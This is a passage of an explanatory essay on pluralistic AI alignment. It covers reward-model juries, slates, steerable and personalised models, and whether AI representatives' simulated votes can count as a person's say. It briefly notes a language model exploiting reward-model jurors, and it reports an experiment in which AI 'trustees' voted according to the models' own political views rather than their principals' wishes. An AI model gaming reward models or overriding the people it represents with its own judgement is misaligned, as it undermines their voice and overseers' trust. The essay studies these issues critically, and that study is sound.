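First, developers collect comparisons from many people and learn a few basic scoring functions that together account for the differences between people. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these functions, like the food rescue formulas, except that the software works out the features from everyone's comparisons. Second, when a user asks a question, a language model writes several different answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and an explicit voting rule picks the one the user sees. Third, developers periodically ask new people a few questions. They keep the basic functions fixed and fit only the new people's weights. Earlier research found that as few as ten comparisons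 can be enough for this. The new people then join the pool of jurors.

Freedman couldn't test this on future values, so she simulated past ones. She created jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by giving them different weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority. Juries of 30 then chose answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. With 20 comparisons per juror, the fitted models ranked 86 to 91% of answer pairs correctly. Juries from different centuries usually chose different answers, as expected, because Freedman had set their values by hand.

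Whoever picks the voting rule has more power over the result when jurors disagree more. For juries from a single century, the most common winner was the same under all four rules in seven of nine cases. For mixed juries, this was true on only one of three questions. On gender equality, the mixed jury most often chose the 16th-century favourite under rules based on first choices, and the 20th-century favourite under the Borda and Copeland rules. The 21st-century favourite was not its most common choice under any rule.

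Freedman also shows how far a jury can lag behind the population. If values shift by at most δ between rounds of recruitment and the jury includes people from the last ω rounds, this lag adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the error. With five rounds, that is 2δ. A longer window brings in more jurors, which reduces sampling error, but their views are older. The calculation ignores anything the fixed basic functions can't express. For example, if nobody in the original data cared about animal welfare, there may be no basic function for it, and then no choice of weights would let later jurors vote on it.

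Freedman suggests that a language model may also find a varied jury harder to fool than a single reward model, because it would have to exploit many jurors at once. This holds only if the jurors make different mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that reward models trained from the same base model may share errors, in which case averaging more of them converges on the shared error. Freedman's jurors would share both a base model and its basic scoring functions, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

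### What a user receives

Freedman's system keeps many positions on the jury but gives each user one answer. An ensemble like that of Halpern and colleagues can pass its range of positions on to users in several ways, and which one is chosen matters to users at least as much as how the ensemble is trained. The table shows what a chatbot's user would get in the earlier example, where 50% of a city wants many more car-free streets, 30% wants more with exemptions and 20% wants no change.

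| Type of system | What the user gets | What the user may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Slate | All three positions | A recommendation |
| Sampled answer | One position at random, "no change" a fifth of the time | That other positions exist |
| Steerable model | The position they ask for | Positions they didn't think to ask for |
| Personalised model | The position the system thinks they hold | That the system made a choice at all |

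Each type needs a different test, as Wu and Bodhwani set out in their October 2026 survey. A slate should have high coverage and high validity. Coverage is the share of positions with real support that the slate includes, and validity is the share of the slate's positions that have real support. If residents hold three positions and a slate lists four, including two of those three, its coverage is two thirds and its validity is one half. Measuring coverage alone would reward a model for inventing more positions.

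The usual test for sampled answers compares the model's percentages with the group's, which can hide a serious omission. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70–20–10 over three answers and a model that splits 70–30–0. The model misplaces only 10% of the probability, but it never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few projects train a model's answers to follow a human distribution. An ensemble of reward models could follow one by picking a reward model at random, in proportion to its weight, each time someone asks. But the user then gets the answer that model scores highest, and pairwise calibration doesn't guarantee that these top answers come up in the right proportions.

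A steerable model should move towards what the named group says, which is harder than changing its answer when someone names the group. Steering an ensemble is also difficult because its reward models have no labels. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a reward model in the ensemble can predict comparisons well without corresponding to any real community, so offering one to users as "the renters' view" would be risky.

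The research is uneven in whose preferences it uses as the standard. Wu and Bodhwani classified 29 works, which contain 38 claims to pluralism because some pursue more than one kind or use more than one standard. The standard is a country or region for 17 claims, a subgroup for 14 and a whole population for 7. By type, 18 claims concern matching a distribution, 16 concern steering and only 4 concern covering the range of views. All four use a whole population as the standard, so none of the classified works tests whether a slate covers the range of views within a particular country or a subgroup such as older people.

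Personalisation falls outside their scheme, because predicting what one user wants doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many. A personalised chatbot could satisfy every resident without showing any of them what their neighbours think. Halpern and colleagues worry that it would create echo chambers, and they see a small ensemble as a compromise that offers some variety without a separate model for everyone. A personalised model is still better for preferences that affect nobody else, such as the length of an answer. On highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these options, though they add that an apparently neutral answer can itself be slanted.

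Someone also has to decide how much weight each position gets. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if a system weights its components equally, splitting one perspective into two gives that perspective more influence, even though nobody has changed their mind. Near-duplicate responses cause the same problem at the level of individual answers.

### When there has to be one result

The planning office could publish a slate of five statements about next year's budget, but it can spend the money only once. The method of equal shares can fund projects for several groups from that budget, so the largest group doesn't have to get everything. Habermolt compromises differently, by producing a single consensus statement that tends to leave out whatever people disagree about. A slate can be used before either method to show the council which positions exist before anyone votes.

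Some decisions can't be divided up like a budget. Suppose 90% of people think a chatbot should refuse to explain how to make a certain poison, and 10% think it should answer. If the chatbot matched these proportions by refusing at random 90% of the time, someone who asked 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting the instructions. A slate with both responses would include the instructions every time. A steerable model would provide them to anyone who chose the permissive setting, and a personalised one to anyone who seemed to want them. In each case the 90% would lose, because they want nobody to get the instructions. A refusal rule therefore has to be the same for everyone who might misuse the answer. People will disagree about which requests to refuse, so the developer needs a voting rule, or some other procedure it can defend, to decide.

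## Whether a simulated preference may count as a person's say

Anyone who defends a collective decision has to explain whose votes went into it. Suppose the planning office's model correctly predicts that a resident who took no part in the consultation would have voted for car-free streets, and the office adds a yes to the count. The total is the same as if she had voted, but she hasn't. Similarly, an estate agent who correctly predicts that she would accept £300,000 for her house can't sell it on that basis. Voting, like selling a house, is something a person does, and until she does it she can refuse, wait or change her mind. A prediction may be excellent evidence of what she would choose, but it alone doesn't give anyone the right to choose for her.

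A person's say doesn't always have to come from her personally. Councillors make decisions for people who voted against them or didn't vote, and courts appoint guardians for people who can't decide for themselves. Their authority comes from rules about who may decide, for how long, and who can remove the decision-maker. A city could pass similar rules for simulated votes, so the fact that nobody cast them isn't enough to rule them out.

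### Resemblance, action and authority

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). A group can represent a population by resembling it, as a good survey sample does. A person can represent others by acting for them, as a lawyer does for a client. A person can also be a representative because others authorised them to act, or because they have to answer to those others afterwards. An elected councillor may resemble few of the people who voted for her, and even a sample that matches a city perfectly has no right to set its taxes, because nobody authorised it to do so.

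Individual accuracy and group error measure how closely a simulation resembles the people it represents, and Jarrett and colleagues' payoff standard measures how well a representative acts for someone. None of these measures whether the simulation has the authority to speak for a person. A simulated resident built from census data has no such authority, however accurate it is, but a Habermolt agent has some even if it is inaccurate, because its user set it up and can overrule it.

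### Delegates and trustees

An authorised representative still has to decide whether to follow people's wishes or its own judgement. A delegate votes as the people it represents would vote, while a trustee votes for what it thinks is best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role to the voters of Bristol in 1774, telling them "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Pitkin thought representatives should use their judgement, but should not keep going against people's wishes without a good explanation.

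An AI trustee's judgement comes from its training, which may have given it political leanings. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 varied Americans, then had four models, all now outdated, vote on policies on their behalf. Some policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage. The rest covered five topics on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in drinking water and vaccination.

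As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it rated how good a yes vote and a no vote would be for the person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the ratings for each option:

total = rating₀ + α × rating₁ + α² × rating₂ + … + α⁵ × rating₅

The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose that, for a shopkeeper, closing the street to cars rates 40 in the first five years and 60 in every later period, while leaving it open always rates 50. If α is 1, closing the street wins by 340 to 300. If α is 0.3, leaving it open wins by 71 to 66. The designer who picks α has therefore decided the shopkeeper's vote. (In a second version, the model gave one short-term and one long-term rating, and the researchers varied the weight on each.)

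Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without giving it a biography. The table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched that view when the trustee gave most weight to the long term.

| Votes on contested policies | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
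| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%, much closer to the models' own position. The models' positions on these policies tended to be liberal, so Republicans' votes changed most. Poorer people's votes also changed much more than richer people's. However, Claude Sonnet moved away from its own position on the minimum wage.

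On the topics with expert agreement, most models' answers moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican profiles' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. Fulay and colleagues count this as a benefit of trustees, but each model's own view already matched the experts' on all five topics. A model that replaced people's views with its own would produce the same pattern, so the experiment can't show that the trustees reasoned well about anyone's interests.

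It also included no real people, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted votes correctly or whether the trustees' votes would have left anyone better off. More data wouldn't fully solve this. A Republican might gain from universal healthcare in the long run, but whether people would gain from it is much of what the parties disagree about, so a trustee can't vote on it without taking a side.

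### The case for AI representation

Without an AI representative, a person is often represented by someone who knows almost nothing about them. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about people who own shares through mutual funds. The fund's managers vote at company meetings on these investors' behalf, with little idea of what they want. When Vanguard, a large fund company, ran a pilot that let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, only 2% of those eligible took part. This is understandable, because there are hundreds of proposals a year and a small investor's shares almost never change the result.

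Other reformers have suggested an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors. Its members could discuss the issues properly, but the assembly would leave out millions of other investors. Fulay, Demir and colleagues instead propose giving each investor an AI representative that would learn their views from multiple-choice and open questions, then vote on every proposal. Unlike a ready-made policy, it could support climate measures in general but make an exception for the industry the investor works in.

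Nobody has yet tested the proposal with real investors, but the case for trying it is fairly strong because the fund already votes their shares for them. A mediocre representative that an investor chose could be better than a manager who has never asked what the investor wants. The argument is weaker for a city referendum, where nobody else casts an absent resident's vote.

Simulation can also serve absent people without voting for them. In *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues propose using simulated communities to try out the rules of a citizens' assembly before it meets, because real trials are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. An organiser might find, for example, that people from some groups drop out of a random sample so often that the assembly needs to invite more of them. The researchers say they don't want to replace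 real participants. They recommend invented personas over copies of individuals, and would check the simulation by having it reproduce a past event.

Mistakes matter less in this use, because real people still attend the assembly and can complain about its rules. The simulation may be more reliable for recruitment rules, because data on who accepts invitations and who drops out could support a reasonable test. Discussion rules are harder to test, because the simulated participants in Flechtner's study didn't change their views the way real ones do.

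### The case against

Predicting someone's vote assumes that they already have a view, but people often form their views by talking to others. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, review evidence that people who take part in structured discussions learn about the issues, revise their opinions and become more willing to accept results they had opposed. A prediction of what a resident thinks today doesn't show what she would think after an evening of discussion with the street's shopkeepers. A model could try to predict that too, but she and the shopkeepers would not have learned anything from each other.

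Enríquez and colleagues conclude that AI should help citizens speak instead of speaking for them. It could translate, explain policy documents, ask people to examine their own reasons, and point out where their contributions overlap. They warn that people who let AI form their opinions may become worse at reasoning for themselves. They want AI kept out of formal decisions.

They criticise one rival by name, liquid democracy, in which people can give their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on again. They cite an experiment in which it did worse than either having everybody vote or letting people abstain. They also object that a few delegates can end up with a lot of influence. Personal AI representatives avoid this in theory, since each acts for one person. But if most of them run on the same model, its leanings could affect thousands of votes.

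Simulated votes are also hard to challenge. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes a milder form of this problem in AI summaries of public comments. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan are about its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood, they might be grouped under "community impact" or left out of the summary, and even the organisers might not notice. Someone who wrote one of those comments can at least compare it with the summary, but a person whom the office simulated has written nothing to compare and may not know the simulation exists.

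The people with most reason to complain are also likely to belong to the same groups. The election replays showed that group errors can fall heavily on large groups, such as men or people with less education. If a city used the same model for every consultation, the same people could lose influence each time.

### Consent, inspection and correction

Supporters of AI representation can answer some of these objections by giving people control over their representatives. If a resident asks for a representative, understands how it works and can dismiss it, it has a much better claim to act for her than a census profile does. But few people may ask. If take-up matched Vanguard's 2%, a city of 100,000 would have 2,000 AI representatives, and the planning office would still not hear from most residents.

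The office could instead represent everyone who doesn't object. That would treat silence as consent, which is hard to justify when many residents don't know about the system. People who ignore consultations are probably also the least likely to send in an objection. Silence is better evidence of consent if every resident has received a clear notice, can refuse easily, and sees the predicted vote in time to change it. Even then, some people abstain on purpose, perhaps because they think the consultation is a sham, and casting a vote for them overrides that choice.

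To control their representative, people also need to see what it does. In Fulay, Demir and colleagues' shareholder proposal, the representative would report each vote with its reasons, and the investor could correct it or add information. Habermolt offers similar tools, but few of its users have revised anything. Corrections also have to come before the decision, because a resident who finds a mistake a year later can't easily get the street reopened. The planning office could write to each resident with their predicted vote and ask them to confirm or change it. That would be a real safeguard, but it would take most of the work of asking residents how they want to vote.

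None of this establishes who is responsible when an AI representative makes a mistake. Fulay, Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the law is unclear about this for shareholder votes. Voters can't remove a model from office, which is a good reason to treat simulated votes as advice. Councillors, whom voters can remove, would then decide whether to accept the advice and have to defend their decision.

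Helping citizens speak also has weaknesses. Enríquez and colleagues hope that translation and simpler language will bring in people who now stay away, but these aids can't convey the views of people who still don't take part, like most of Bowling Green's residents. The researchers also cite evidence that AI-written messages change people's views on policy as effectively as human-written ones, so a tool that helps a resident phrase her opinion could also alter it, though she can read the result before she sends it.

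In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) suggest that when a community designs its rules for AI, simulated participants might stand in for people whom organisers can't otherwise reach. This would require researchers to establish where such simulations are valid. Leibo and colleagues add that consulting the people themselves could be worthwhile even if they gave the same answers as the simulations, because it might make them more willing to accept the rules.

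### Are preferences the right thing to aggregate?

Both sides of this argument usually assume that a good decision combines what people prefer. The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for doing so. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, so that a utility function can describe them, and that everyone holds the same beliefs. Suppose an AI system's preferences satisfy the axioms too, and that it prefers x to y whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone's:

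U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that real people fit these assumptions. People sometimes can't say which of two very different options is better, in which case no single utility function describes their preferences. Their preferences also change, and not always because they have learned something. People adapt to what is available, so a resident who has never had a reliable bus service may not think to ask for one, and even a perfect simulation of her preferences would then omit it.

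Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are evidence about what matters to people but should not be the target of alignment. In one example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. That is good evidence of what users would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should generate them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think there is a case for giving copyright holders a veto. Annotators who judge whether a response is harmless also often apply a standard rather than report what they would like to read.

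Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should help its user without harming others. People may disagree about norms too, but they reply that groups can use separate systems when those systems hardly affect anyone else, and that in other cases people have good reason to agree at least on minimum safety standards. They also expect people to agree more easily on norms than on how to weigh everyone's preferences against each other.

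Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that an AI system could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. This brings back the problem of authority, because someone has to simulate the negotiation to find out what residents would agree to, and a predicted agreement, like a predicted vote, is not a real one. Real negotiations avoid this problem but tend to favour whoever has more bargaining power, which is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the parties need a fair starting position.

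In *A Matter of Principle?*, the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling describe alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims, and argue that AI systems should follow principles that come out of a fair process. This lets designers justify a system to people with different values. A claim can also carry weight that a preference lacks. For example, a wheelchair user's claim to be able to reach the pharmacy still counts even if more people would enjoy a café terrace on the ramp.

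But people disagree about which processes are fair. One resident may think everyone in the city should have an equal vote, while another may think people who live on the street should count for more. They could also disagree about the fairness of any process for settling this. Gabriel and Keeling's approach may still help rule out bad processes, since nearly everyone would reject one that let a developer decide in secret.

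Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together despite deep disagreement because conventions and institutions keep conflict under control, so people don't need to share values or principles. They conclude that an AI system should behave appropriately for its setting, and that appropriate behavior differs between a comedy-writing tool and a kindergarten. Each community would adapt its own copy of a general model, while the company behind that model would remain responsible for basic safety and legal limits. People who disliked one community's rules could move to another.

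But a community can regard terrible things as appropriate. Leibo and colleagues themselves give the example of slavery. They also imagine an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and they offer no general rule for when the company behind the model should intervene. Freedom to leave doesn't help people who can't leave, as enslaved people could not. Preference aggregation has an advantage here, despite its faults, because an equal count of everyone's preferences would have included those of enslaved people, though only if the people running the count had put them on the list.

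### Who belongs to the population?

Aggregation axioms apply to a given list of people, so they can't be used to decide who should be on it. Anonymity requires a rule to treat everyone on the list alike, however the list was chosen. Leaving someone out of Harsanyi's sum has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero. Harsanyi needed a separate argument for equal weights, and it also applies only to the people in the sum.

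The choice of whom to count can decide the result. Suppose 5,000 people live downtown, and 60% of them want car-free streets. Another 4,000 drive in to work, and 25% of them do. If the planning office counts only residents, the proposal wins by 3,000 to 2,000. If it also counts commuters, the proposal loses by 5,000 to 4,000. Majority rule satisfies the same axioms in both cases.

A common principle is to include everyone a decision affects. For some questions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and suggest choosing annotators from the people a harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it. This is sensible for judging abuse aimed at a particular group. It is harder to apply to a decision about a street, where a shopkeeper who may lose customers and a child with asthma could both claim to be the most affected.

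In the proposal for AI representatives of shareholders, each investor's voting power is their share of the money in the fund, so someone with $100,000 counts as much as 100 people with $1,000 each. This is normal in a company but would be unacceptable in a city vote, and making the representatives more accurate would not make it fairer.

Simulation makes the choice of population more important because it is so easy to add people. The planning office could include commuters, children and even future residents, whom an ordinary consultation would struggle to reach or could not reach. But it has no votes from future residents to check its predictions against. An official could also try several populations and publish only the one that gives the desired result. The office should therefore choose the population before it runs the simulation, publish its reasons, and show how the result changes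 under reasonable alternatives. Mishra advises AI developers to disclose their voting rules, and they should also disclose the populations they use.

People can't settle the question just by voting on it, because they would first need to know who could vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Cities don't have to solve it from scratch because the law already defines who may vote, and people it excludes can campaign or go to court. Chatbot developers have no such rules when they choose whose feedback to collect. Weinberg raises a similar concern about AI deliberation tools, where the design choices of unelected private companies affect which voices get heard. Users who dislike a chatbot's behaviour can switch to another, but that option doesn't help people who never use it and still have to live with what it tells their neighbours, employer or council.
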